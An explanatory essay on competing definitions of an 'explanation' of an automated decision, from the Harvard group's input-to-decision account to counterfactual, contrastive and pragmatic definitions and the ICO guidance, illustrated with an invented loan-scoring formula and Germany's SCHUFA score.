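# What counts as an explanation of an automated decision

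## The 2017 definition and a loan refusal to test it on

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes with little or no human judgment in the individual case. Lenders use such systems to decide whether to grant credit, and shops and phone companies use them to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or sign a contract. European data protection law covers a narrower class of decisions. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) describes these as decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person often wants to know why the system decided as it did, but scholars disagree about what would count as an answer. It could be the facts the system used, the rule that turned them into a result, or a defence of that rule.

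A model is the part of the system that turns facts about a case (the inputs) into a result (the output). Some models are formulas written by a person. Others are produced by machine learning, in which a computer fits the model to past cases. When the output is a number, the operator usually sets a threshold it must reach for a yes. A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs are visible to outsiders but whose workings are not, either because the owner keeps them secret or because they are too complicated to follow.

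An invented lender can serve as a test case. It scores every applicant with one formula and approves anyone who reaches 60:

score = 20 + 0.8 × yearly income in thousands of euros + 4 × years in current job − 10 × missed payments

One applicant earns 40,000 euros, has been in the job for three years and has missed one payment. The score is 20 + 32 + 12 − 10 = 54, and the lender refuses the loan.

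The formula and its threshold are a global explanation because they describe how the system treats everybody. The sum that ends in 54 is a local explanation, which covers one decision. Wachter and colleagues drew much the same distinction between "system functionality" and "specific decisions". They added that a provider can explain only the system in general before a decision, but can explain both afterwards. They made an exception for a provider that uses a simple linear model and discloses all of it, since people can then in principle work out the reasons for a decision in advance. The invented lender's model is simple enough for this exception to apply. If this applicant had the formula, they could have predicted the refusal before applying.

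### The definition and its three questions

Doshi-Velez and Kortz wrote *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) on behalf of a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. They observed that in everyday speech any clarifying information can be an explanation, including an account of how gravity works or how to bake a cake. For decisions, they defined an explanation more narrowly, as a "human-interpretable description of the process" by which a decision-maker went from "a particular set of inputs" to "a particular conclusion". We can call this an input-to-decision account. Other papers use the word differently. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as any information that contributes to a target group's understanding. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) says that machine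 learning "re-purposed" the term, mostly for simplified approximations of complex models.

An accurate description can still be useless, so Doshi-Velez and Kortz also say that an explanation should let an observer tell how far a given input determined or influenced the output. In other words, it should answer at least one of three questions: What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases get the same one?

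The factors in the refusal are income, time in the job and the missed payment. Ranking them by significance, which is the ideal in the 2017 paper, is harder than naming them. Income contributed the most points, 32 against 12 for the job, but those points counted in the applicant's favour, and only the missed payment lowered the score. One could instead rank the factors by how far the score moves when each of them changes, which is closer to the paper's idea of finding the "most sensitive feature". The missed payment then ranks first at 10 points, compared with 4 for a year in the job and 0.8 for a thousand euros of income. But if income is measured in steps of 20,000 euros, each step is worth 16 points and income ranks first again. Even though the formula is simple and fully known, the main factor depends on how significance is measured, which the definition does not specify.

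Whether a change would have mattered is a question with a clearer answer. The applicant fell six points short. An income of 47,500 euros or four and a half years in the job would have closed the gap exactly, and with no missed payment the score would have been 64. Any one of these changes would have been enough by itself, so the lender has three correct replies to "why was I refused?" and can choose which to give. Some replies are more useful to the applicant than others. The applicant can reach four and a half years by staying in the job another eighteen months, but nobody can undo a missed payment that really happened. Changing one factor at a time also misses combinations of smaller changes that would have been enough. An income of 45,000 euros or a fourth year in the job would raise the score only to 58, but the two together would raise it to 62.

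The authors valued this question most where information has both proper and improper uses, such as race in American college admissions. An observer can vary the information and compare the effect on the output with the effect expected from proper use.

Explaining why similar cases were decided differently requires a second case. Suppose another applicant also earns 40,000 euros and has three years in the job, but has never missed a payment. That person scores 64 and gets the loan, and the missed payment accounts for the whole difference. A third applicant, with 65,000 euros, a job that started this week and two missed payments, differs greatly from the first but scores 52 and gets the same refusal. Doshi-Velez and Kortz were concerned here with consistency. A bank may properly consider income, but people would trust it less if it gave income different weight in apparently similar cases. The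 invented lender cannot vary the weight, since a thousand euros adds 0.8 points for everyone, but a machine-learned model might well do so.

Real scores can be almost this simple. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, introduced a score in March 2026 that adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. One criterion is the number of inquiries from outside the banking sector in the past twelve months, and SCHUFA gives the full 99 points for none or one and 0, the minimum, for four or more. Yet in vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations on complaints from March to May, several people objected that they could not see which factors had lowered their rating or how to raise it. The federation analysed especially striking cases, so the report doesn't show how common the problem is. Many complainants wanted to know why their rating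 had dropped when SCHUFA changed systems, a question that the loan example leaves out. Adding up the points under the new rules explains the new score but not the drop. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, reported that SCHUFA also runs other models alongside this open score, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages.

### Reasons or a description

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kortz wrote that when people talk about an explanation for a decision, they generally mean the "reasons or justifications for that particular outcome". But the next sentence defines an explanation as a description of a process and does not mention reasons or justifications.

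On the most charitable reading, the authors were contrasting one outcome with the system in general and did not notice that they were also choosing between reasons and process. The difference matters little when a person makes the decision, because a loan officer who says "you missed a payment" is usually both reporting what weighed in the decision and defending the refusal. The formula's calculation, "20 + 32 + 12 − 10 = 54, and 54 is below 60", describes the process completely, but it gives no reason why one missed payment should subtract as many points as two and a half years in a job add, or why the threshold should be 60. An applicant who accepts the arithmetic but disputes the rule needs a justification, which the definition as worded does not require.

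### When a decision-maker owes an explanation

The working group thought that only some decisions call for an explanation. Explaining takes time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so the profession expects this only of new doctors. Explanations can also mislead, because people are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons after the fact. Doshi-Velez and Kortz therefore looked for what is common to the cases where society does think someone owes an explanation, and they found three conditions.

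- The decision affects someone other than the decision-maker. Investors who lose their own money owe nobody an account of their strategy, but a client whose money they lose may be entitled to one.
- Knowing whether the decision was a mistake has some value, because someone can still put the harm right or decide better next time. A casino gains nothing from hearing why a gambler bet on the winning number.
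- There is some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur. The inputs may look wrong (a surgeon who puts off an operation because of the phase of the moon, a lender who never checked the credit report), the outcome may make no sense, or the decision-maker may have an incentive to abuse the position, as company directors sometimes do.

The refused applicant easily meets the first two conditions, because the refusal hurts and the lender could correct a false record and score the application again. The third condition, some sign of error, is harder to meet. Someone who has seen only the word "refused" does not know that a missed payment went into the score, and so has no reason to suspect that the lender recorded another person's missed payment by mistake. Often the applicant would need the explanation in order to suspect an error at all. But all three conditions are matters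 of degree and none is decisive alone, and less evidence of error may be enough where an injury is serious and plainly reparable.

They found a rough match for all three in American law. A person who sues must have standing, which involves an actual injury and the prospect of a remedy, and must then allege some mistake or wrongdoing before the other side has to explain itself. Beyond that, practice varies widely. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a badly designed product, whatever its explanation for the design. Spouses once had to prove adultery, abuse or desertion to get a divorce, but California dropped the requirement in 1969 and every state now offers divorce without stated grounds. In most discrimination cases the plaintiff must first produce some evidence of intentional bias, but in jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing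 disproportionate exclusion by race or gender can be enough to shift the burden.

The explanations required of public bodies and courts vary just as much. An administrative agency must publicly explain a new policy, but when applying it to a particular case, the agency need only show that its decision was not arbitrary or random. A judge can rule on a request for a hearing with almost no explanation but must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error. Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. One argument for this rule is that jurors who had to answer to the public would be tempted to reach popular but legally wrong verdicts.

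Doshi-Velez and Kortz concluded from this survey that the law varies widely on when someone must give an explanation but very little on what it should contain, namely whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. Their examples support the first claim better than the second. The sentencing judge fits the second claim, since a defendant can check which facts about the offence raised the sentence. The agency with a new policy doesn't fit, because it is defending a rule before any case has come up and there are no inputs to trace.

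### Tests that leave the box closed

The working group thought a machine could supply an explanation of this kind, although many people in 2017 saw AI systems as indecipherable black boxes. Doshi-Velez and Kortz argued that explanation is different from transparency, because explaining a decision doesn't require tracing the flow of bits through a computer, just as it doesn't require a person to trace the signals through their neurons. They reduced the legal requirement to two technical properties.

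One is local explanation, in which an engineer varies the inputs of a single case and watches how the output changes. The engineer can repeat this as often as needed, with reproducible results. For one refused borrower, the output might be most sensitive to earlier payments, and for another, to income.

The other is counterfactual faithfulness, which means that what the explanation implies about changed inputs must be true. If a lender says it refused a loan because of insufficient income, and the income figure turns out to be a bookkeeping error, the borrower will expect to get the loan. In the paper's notation, the AI system takes inputs *x* and gives a prediction *ŷ*. A separate explanation system takes the same *x* and gives a simple rule with its own prediction *ỹ*. The explanation is faithful if *ỹ* ≈ *ŷ* for *x* and for inputs near it. The predictions need not match for inputs far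 from *x*. For example, an explanation about an elderly, frail patient should also apply to one who is slightly less frail, but it need not apply to a young patient with a different illness.

The loan example shows why the wording of an explanation matters. Suppose the lender gives "insufficient income" as the reason, and a clerk then discovers that the applicant earns 45,000 euros, not 40,000. The corrected score is 58, and the lender refuses again. The explanation was true in the sense that a high enough income would have secured the loan, but it led the applicant to expect that the correction would be enough. "Income below 47,500 euros" would have passed the test. Even that rule is reliable only for similar applicants. It matches the lender's model for everyone with three years in the job and one missed payment. But for an applicant with 40,000 euros, one missed payment and five years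 in the job, it predicts a refusal, while the model gives a score of 62 and the loan is approved. The 2017 definition leaves it to judgment how similar the applicants must be.

They also pointed out that both properties "can be satisfied without knowing the details" of how the system reached its decision. They counted this as an advantage, since a company can then explain its decisions and keep its trade secrets. But it fits poorly with their definition, which requires a description of the process. Suppose a tester has never seen the lender's formula and can only submit applications. Without the missed payment, the application is approved. With it, the application is refused at an income of 47,000 euros and approved at 48,000. After these three trials the tester knows that the missed payment was decisive and roughly what income is needed, which is enough to answer the question about changed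 factors. But the lender might be adding points, looking applicants up in a table or running a neural network, and any of these could return the same three answers. The tester can therefore describe how the output depends on the inputs, but not the process that produced it.

One can reconcile the two by taking "process" to mean only which factors mattered and how much, and the remark about neurons suggests that the authors would have agreed. But then the word adds nothing to their rule about influence. A post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision, would count as much as the formula, provided that its predictions matched the formula's for similar cases. That is enough for some purposes, such as deciding whether gender played a role in a refusal. The authors proposed running the case again with the gender reversed. If the outcome changes and the role was improper,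 they considered that a legally sufficient explanation. They thought the law does not require going further to establish whether bad data or a bad algorithm was the cause.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz saw that the reversal test can miss proxies for a protected characteristic. The invented lender's formula has no entry for age, so changing an applicant's recorded age never changes the score. But years in the job can stand in for age, since no 22-year-old has been in a job for fifteen years. Machine learning systems can build such proxies from large amounts of innocent-looking data. Shopping patterns, for instance, can reveal age, gender and social status. Doshi-Velez and Kortz concluded that to check that a system is not using a protected characteristic, somebody has to collect that characteristic, under rules that forbid any other use of it.

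Other difficulties concern the inputs. A loan form already uses familiar terms such as income and years, but a driving system receives sensor readings and a security camera receives pixels, so an engineer must first train the system to connect these with things people have words for. That works best when the relevant factors are known in advance, and in a lawsuit they often emerge only afterwards. Without data on age, for example, nobody can look for its proxies. Designers must also store the data from each decision so that someone can probe it later. Where too many inputs interact, the 2017 paper would accept "too complex" as a reason for not giving an explanation, in a small proportion of cases.

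### Alternatives, and the standard the group proposed

Explanation is one of three tools for accountability that Doshi-Velez and Kortz describe. Another is statistical evidence, which judges a system by its results. It can show that an automatic landing system has fewer incidents than human pilots, or that a loan system approves more men than women when other factors are equal. Some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate results, but those results cannot settle blame in a single case. The hypothetical lender could have an excellent repayment record and still have refused this applicant over a payment that someone else missed.

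A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a system has some property. Such proofs are why people trust encryption without asking for an explanation. The loan formula allows a modest guarantee that no applicant ever loses points by earning more. Guarantees require a problem that someone can state exactly, and most real problems are hard to state that way. In the paper's comparison, explanation is useful for these harder problems, where the objectives are unclear and the inputs may be wrong.

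They recommended that, for now, AI systems meet a standard of explanation similar to the one for people, so that a system could explain its decision wherever the law would require a human to. Decision-makers could then not avoid giving an explanation by using software, and developers would not spend money on explanations that nobody is entitled to, such as why a toaster stopped when it did. For loans, they thought society might accept a somewhat less accurate system if it could verify that the system does not discriminate. They admitted that they had little data on what explanations cost. The paper calls this level of explanation "generally" feasible for machines, while Doshi-Velez and Kortz were slightly less confident in their summary on the Berkman Klein Center's website, where they wrote "often".

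Meeting a similar standard takes different work for people and for computers. People can usually give reasons afterwards, though not always the true ones. A computer can store its inputs and intermediate steps exactly, but only if a designer arranged for that beforehand. The standard also has the same gaps as the law on human decisions. If a loan officer may lawfully refuse this applicant without giving a reason, so may the lender that uses the formula.

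## Competing definitions of explanation and their relation to interpretability

If the lender owes the refused applicant an explanation, the definition it follows determines what it has to write. Researchers use several definitions besides the Harvard group's. Some accept a list of the inputs that influenced the decision. Others want a cause that accounts for this outcome rather than a different one, a statement of what would have changed the outcome, or information that helps a particular person understand it.

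### Listing the inputs

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, quote the least demanding definition from earlier machine-learning research, which treats an explanation as the collection of features (inputs) that contributed to a decision in a given example. The applicant's letter would list income, time in current job, and missed payments. The list would be accurate, but the lender could send the same letter to somebody with one missed payment and a score of 90.

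Feature attribution methods make the list more useful by giving each input a number for its share in the outcome. Here the numbers are +32 for income, +12 for the job and −10 for the missed payment. The applicant can now see whether each input raised or lowered the total, but not why the total fell short, because the list leaves out the 20 starting points and the threshold of 60.

Sheh and Monteath thought the definition was too narrow. They argued that naming the inputs explains less than showing how the model used them, as a decision tree or a chain of rules does. For example, "You needed 60 points, and your missed payment took off ten" shows how the model used the missed payment. An explanation can also cover how the model was derived from its training data and background knowledge, a kind they considered largely forgotten. The applicant would need this kind to find out why a missed payment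 takes off ten points and not five.

They also attributed a dispute among researchers to differing definitions of explanation. A neural network is a machine-learned model with so many interacting parts that nobody can follow its calculation by eye. Some researchers say that such networks cannot explain their decisions, while others publish methods for explaining them. The two groups can agree on every technical fact and still disagree about what counts as an explanation. If a list of influential inputs is enough, the networks are already explainable.

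### Why this outcome and not another?

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. Because that history is endless, the difficulty is choosing which causes to give. Miller found that people rarely expect all the causes and are good at picking one or two.

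In Miller's account, a contrast guides the choice of explanation. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the other. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the event that happened the fact and the one that did not the foil. Suppose Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. That is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

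Asking why a loan was refused rather than approved does little to narrow the answer, even though approval is the obvious contrast. Peter Lipton argued that "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to a request for all the causes of P, and the applicant's question has this form because a loan decision has only two outcomes. To get a short answer, the applicant has to compare the refusal with something more specific.

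Miller reports a scheme by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that includes contrasts between two objects and between one object at two times. In the loan example, the missed payment explains why the applicant was refused when the otherwise identical applicant got the loan. Income explains why the applicant was refused when a colleague with the same three years in the job and one missed payment, who earns 50,000 euros, scored 62. The applicant may also ask why the same lender said yes last year. Suppose they then had the same income, two years in the job and no missed payment, which gives exactly 60. Since then, the extra year has added four points and the missed payment has taken off ten. The people who complained to vzbv that their rating had dropped when SCHUFA changed systems were also comparing two times, but in their case the rules had changed as well.

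Miller concluded that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is "causal attribution", which leaves the person to work out an explanation alone. By this standard, neither the list of inputs nor the bare sum that ends in 54 explains the refusal. The sum would satisfy the Harvard definition of an explanation as a description of a process. But the Harvard group also asks why two similar cases came out differently, which is a contrast of the kind Miller describes.

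Van Bouwel and Weber rejected the idea that every why-question has an implicit foil. They argued that people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a plain fact came about, and then need an unbroken chain of causes. An applicant who wants to learn how credit scoring works would be better off with the whole formula than with one difference between the fact and a foil. Miller's evidence also comes mostly from people explaining things to other people. It is reasonable to infer that people want the same from a machine, and Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which people often asked software "why not" questions, but most of the literature in the survey does not test this inference.

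### What would have changed the outcome

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a fixed form of words. A counterfactual explanation states that the system returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. The invented lender would write, "You earn 40,000 euros. With 47,500 euros, we would have approved the loan."

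The idea of a counterfactual explanation comes from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers have proposed that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this condition to say that a fact explains someone's belief if they would not have held the belief without that fact. The belief need not be sensible. If someone trusts a neighbour because the neighbour is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, though it has no bearing on whether the neighbour deserves it. Likewise, a counterfactual about a loan shows what the lender's model depends on, but not whether the model is any good.

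Assuming that everything else stays the same can mislead. Suppose the applicant finds a new employer who pays 47,500 euros. The applicant's time in the job falls to zero, the score drops to 48, and the lender refuses again. To be approved in a new job, they would need to earn 62,500 euros. Wachter and colleagues allowed for such cases by letting a counterfactual change several variables together, such as income and career.

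They also wanted the change to be as small as possible, so that the explanation describes the "closest possible world" with a different result. Philosophers have no agreed way to measure such distances, for example to decide whether 7,500 euros is a smaller change than eighteen months in the same job, and the paper does not choose one. It recommends offering several different counterfactuals, selected with some regard for what the person can change.

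The Harvard group had asked whether changing a factor would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues made the answer to nearly the same question the whole explanation. They pointed out that writers on the subject usually meant an attempt to convey an algorithm's internal logic, whereas a counterfactual describes how the decision depended on facts outside the algorithm. A counterfactual also differs from Miller's foil, which is a different outcome, because it supplies different inputs that would have led to that outcome.

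Wachter and colleagues argued that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of these aims requires the internal logic. Their case is strong for getting a better decision, but whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision depends on which counterfactual the lender picks. Suppose an applicant's file wrongly includes somebody else's missed payment. "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan" would reveal the mistake, but "With 47,500 euros, we would have approved the loan" would not. Both statements are correct, and the lender can meet the definition by sending either one.

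### Information that helps someone understand

Pragmatic accounts define an explanation by what it does for the person who receives it. *In Terms of Explainability*, a 2026 proposal from software engineering, compares four of them. The most demanding, by Köhl and colleagues, counts information as an explanation only if it makes any representative of a target group understand a given aspect of the matter in a given context. Chazette's definition requires only that the information contribute to the recipient's understanding. A letter that gives the applicant only a partial understanding would therefore meet Chazette's definition but not Köhl's. The 2026 proposal also requires only a contribution to understanding, but it adds a goal to the matter, target group and context that every explanation must have.

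Before a lender can write a letter explaining its decision, it has to know who the reader is and what they need. For a first-time borrower who still wants the loan, a good letter might say, "If you stay in your job for another eighteen months and nothing else changes, we will approve you." A debt adviser who sees many of this lender's customers would learn more from the formula and the threshold. If an explanation is something that improves the reader's understanding, the text alone can't show whether either of these is one. Somebody would have to check whether the reader understands more after reading it.

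If an explanation is defined only by its effect on the listener, false information can qualify, because it can also leave people feeling that they understand. Miller noted that if the aim is to create trust, persuading someone could in some cases matter more than giving the true cause. Sheh and Monteath were willing to let a service robot give a plausible explanation in place of the true one, but few people would accept this from a lender.

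The final definition in *In Terms of Explainability* admits only "provably correct" information that "measurably" contributes to understanding. Information is "correct" if it can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, though the authors concede that any model of the surroundings will be idealised. A lender's formula can easily meet this standard. A loan officer's honest recollection of why they turned somebody down never could, yet most people would call it an explanation. The authors write that these requirements "are not necessary for explanations" and that they added them because false explanations are undesirable, so the definition is better read as a definition of a good explanation. They tried out the requirements on two invented traffic scenarios and did not measure anyone's understanding.

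### Three meanings of "process"

The Harvard group defined an explanation as the description of a process, but writers on automated decisions use "process" for different things. It can mean the computation in a single case, which here consists of the steps that lead to 54 and the comparison with 60.

An explanation can also mean an account of the whole procedure by which an organisation reached the decision, including what its staff did. When a lender refuses a loan, for example, a clerk may have typed in the applicant's income, a credit bureau supplied the payment record, and a loan officer looked at the score before signing the refusal. If the officer could have approved the loan anyway, an account of how the score was calculated leaves out the most important step, which was the officer's decision to refuse.

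A still wider sense of explanation covers how the organisation designed and oversees the system, including who chose the three factors, which past loans the lender used to set the weights, and who approved the threshold.

British guidance uses the word in this last sense. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. They published it in May 2020, according to Leslie and Briggs's (2021) workbook of the same name, which summarises it. One part of the guidance, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, separates "process-based" explanations, which demonstrate good governance in the design and use of a system, from "outcome-based" ones, which clarify the result of a particular decision.

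The Harvard definition is therefore "outcome-based", although it contains the word "process". An applicant who asked for a process-based explanation, hoping to see the calculation, would receive a description of tests and oversight. An explanation of the part staff played is also outcome-based. Under the guidance, where people are meaningfully involved, organisations should make clear how and why a person, with the system's help, reached the judgment.

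The guidance applies this split to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The data explanation may be the most useful to the refused applicant after the rationale. Its outcome-based half covers which data the lender used about this person and where the data came from, so it would reveal a wrongly recorded missed payment. The process-based half covers how the lender collected its training data and checked its quality. A responsibility explanation mostly concerns governance, but it should also include how to ask for a human review. Leslie and Briggs point out that the guidance is not a statutory code. The ICO placed it under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025.

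"Process-centric explanation" is a similar term with much the same scope. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) call for explanations that cover the choices people made while developing and deploying a system, and the reasons for those choices. Existing documentation might list which past loans the lender learned from. A process-centric explanation would add why the lender chose those loans, whom it left out, and what harm that could do. The intended readers are affected people and their lawyers. Yurrita and colleagues set out a vision and had no examples to test. They listed how to write and evaluate such explanations as open problems.

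An explanation of this sort could give the reason the threshold is 60 but leave out the applicant's score of 54. An input-to-decision account would include the score but could omit the reason for the threshold. An applicant who wants to dispute both the rule and its application would need both explanations.

### What people mean by interpretability

Papers on explanation nearly always use the word interpretability too, and they agree even less on what it means. Some writers, such as Miller, explicitly equate it with explainability. Miller borrows Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Under this definition, one way to help the observer understand is to explain the decision, and another is to make decisions in a way that is easier to understand from the start.

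Others reserve the word "explanation" for a second model that approximates a black box. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this usage in 2019, when she urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position. It defines an interpretable model as a "glass box" whose workings developers and domain experts can follow directly, while explainable AI usually relies on a second model that imitates a black box. The paper argues that if the second model were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the second. An explanation of a real black box is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

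The argument works against an imitation presented as a substitute for the entire model. It is weaker against a single counterfactual, such as "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan." The lender can check that claim by running the application again, and it can be true even if the rest of the model stays unknown. But Sheh and Monteath observed that a user may be unable to distinguish between an account taken from the model itself and one that a separate method made up to fit the result. If a three-factor formula is enough for the lender's decisions, using it spares customers that doubt.

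In the glossary, a glass box is a model that is transparent to developers and domain experts, and the applicant is neither. Afroogh and colleagues recognise elsewhere in the glossary that opacity depends on who is looking, so the same model can be a glass box to its developers and a black box to its users. Interpretability is therefore hard to treat as a property of the model alone.

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) breaks the word up into several properties. (This Lipton is a computer scientist, not the philosopher who wrote about foils.) He divided the subject into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanations, which concern what else one can learn from it. He then described transparency at three levels:

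- Simulatability concerns the entire model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses these terms, counts a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Someone can examine each input or weight and understand it separately.
- Algorithmic transparency, in the 2016 paper, concerns the training algorithm, the procedure that produced the model.

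The last of these, algorithmic transparency, has since changed its meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to the procedure a model follows to produce an output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies it to the path from input to output. The invented lender's formula is transparent in this newer sense, because anyone can work through it with a pencil, each weight has a plain meaning, and the path from income to score is open. As far as the applicant can tell, it is not transparent in the older sense, because the applicant has no idea how the lender arrived at its weights.

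A model can also be decomposable without being simulatable. If a lender replaced the formula with 5,000 one-line rules, such as "subtract one point if the applicant has moved house twice in a year", each rule would be clear by itself, but no applicant could work out their own result in their head. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes the same point about models with a very large number of simple rules.

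Finally, some writers treat interpretability as a relation between a model and an observer. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines it as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, such as an event, a model or an account. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make something understandable. By these definitions, the loan formula is more interpretable to a bookkeeper than to someone who has never seen a weighted sum. The applicant also has to interpret the lender's letter, and may not understand it as the lender meant it. Zhong adds that whether the applicant understood it is an empirical question, which can't be answered by showing that the information was available.

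### A readable model without an answer, and an answer without a readable model

Some of the writers Zhong reviewed think a transparent model explains its decisions by default. Others hold that an explainable model is automatically interpretable, but that an interpretable model may not yield a valid explanation.

An applicant who has never missed a payment enters 40,000 euros and three years into the lender's published formula, gets 64, and expects the loan. The lender refuses because its records include a missed payment that belongs to somebody else. The applicant can easily read the formula but can't learn from it why they were refused, because the error is in the records. A defender of transparency can fairly reply that the lender should have disclosed the inputs as well, which would solve this case. With the 5,000 rules, however, an applicant could have both the rules and the inputs and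 still need a computer to find the answer.

The tester who could only submit applications to the lender is the opposite case. They learned that the missed payment was decisive, but a neural network that nobody could read might have returned the same answers. If a correct counterfactual is an explanation, somebody can explain some decisions made by an opaque model.

Interpretability and explanation are independent only if interpretability means a property of the model and counterfactuals count as explanations. Afroogh and colleagues would probably object that the tester has described the network's behaviour, not what it computes. In Miller's terms, the tester understands a cause of the decision, which makes the decision more interpretable, so the example no longer separates the two ideas. A lender that advertises an "interpretable" model has therefore promised applicants nothing definite about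 what they will learn when it refuses them.

### How researchers and practitioners use the words

Evidence on actual usage is limited. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) collected 100 articles that reported studies with real users, searching eight databases in September 2023 and running a supplementary search in January 2024. They extracted the articles' definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI" (explainable AI) and counted the keywords in each group of definitions.

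"Understand" was common in definitions of explanation (7 occurrences), explainability (9) and XAI (15). "Justification" (3) and "causality" (2) were distinctive of definitions of explanation, and "transparency" (8) and "trust" (4) of definitions of XAI. "AI" occurred 45 times in definitions of XAI and never among the keywords for explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggested that explanation is an older idea with no special tie to AI.

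Because these figures count keywords, and a long definition can contribute several, they do not show how common each view was among the papers. The review also left out papers without user studies, which excludes much of the technical work on interpretable models. Still, the figures fit the pragmatic accounts better than the Harvard wording, because authors who work with users tend to define these terms by what people come to understand.

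For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues contacted 94 specialists in software that processes human language and interviewed 15 of them between December 2023 and September 2024. The table of participants lists ten from industry and five from universities, but the limitations section gives nine and six.

Seven of the 15 people said "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Yet ten said explainability concerns a model's output or decision, and ten said interpretability concerns its inner workings. Since seven and ten add up to 17, at least two people must have called the terms interchangeable and also given one of them a distinct meaning. Dhaini and colleagues also found that practitioners used the terms more consistently than researchers did, but this is weak evidence because the study included only five or six researchers.

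The 15 participants' answers about their tools may matter more than their definitions of explanation. All of them used methods that alter parts of the input and measure the effect on the output, most often the feature attribution methods SHAP and LIME. So whatever definition they favoured, they mostly produced lists of influential inputs. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their purposes. The sample is small and consists of people who build or study such systems, so the results don't show whether an affected person would be satisfied with such a list.

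### One definition or one for each purpose

Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted shared definitions, which would make the field easier for newcomers to learn. *In Terms of Explainability* connects them to standards and audits, since no auditor can certify that a system is explainable while the word has four meanings. Afroogh and colleagues argue that loose terms let some defenders of explainable AI change their claims whenever critics test them. Loose terms also help vendors who promise an explanation and deliver a list of inputs.

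The ICO's guidance starts from a dictionary definition of an explanation, the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear, but recommends no single approach because what people find useful varies with the decision, the setting and the person. Wachter and colleagues likewise proposed judging an explanation's content by the action it is meant to support. Even the unified definition of 2026 is general only because it leaves the target group, the context and the goal unspecified. Two lenders could both adopt it, specify these differently, and send the same applicant letters with no fact in common.

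A broad definition of explanation works as a label for the subject, but not as a test of whether a particular loan applicant has been told enough. That test has to specify who the explanation is for and what question it should answer. An applicant who wants the loan next year needs to know of a change they can realistically make, and the lender should check that the change would still work if other inputs changed with it. An applicant who suspects an error needs the inputs as the lender recorded them, with their sources. An applicant who thinks the rule is wrong needs the lender's reasons for it. An auditor who checks for consistency needs many cases or the model itself.

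Accuracy is the one requirement that should not vary with an explanation's purpose. An applicant can act on a partial answer, but a false one may lead them to stay in a job for eighteen months for nothing. The later version of the 2026 definition improves on its predecessors on this point, even if most lenders could not meet the standard set by "provably". A lender could more easily test for the Harvard group's counterfactual faithfulness.

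## Arguments over whether affected people need a justification instead

An applicant can know exactly how the lender arrived at 54 points and still ask whether the lender was right to decide that way. "You lost ten points for a missed payment" explains the score, while "Counting missed payments is lawful, relevant and proportionate" justifies the rule by giving reasons to think it is right or at least permitted. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, where an explanation reports what actually happened in the decision process and a justification offers reasons that the affected person could find reasonable.

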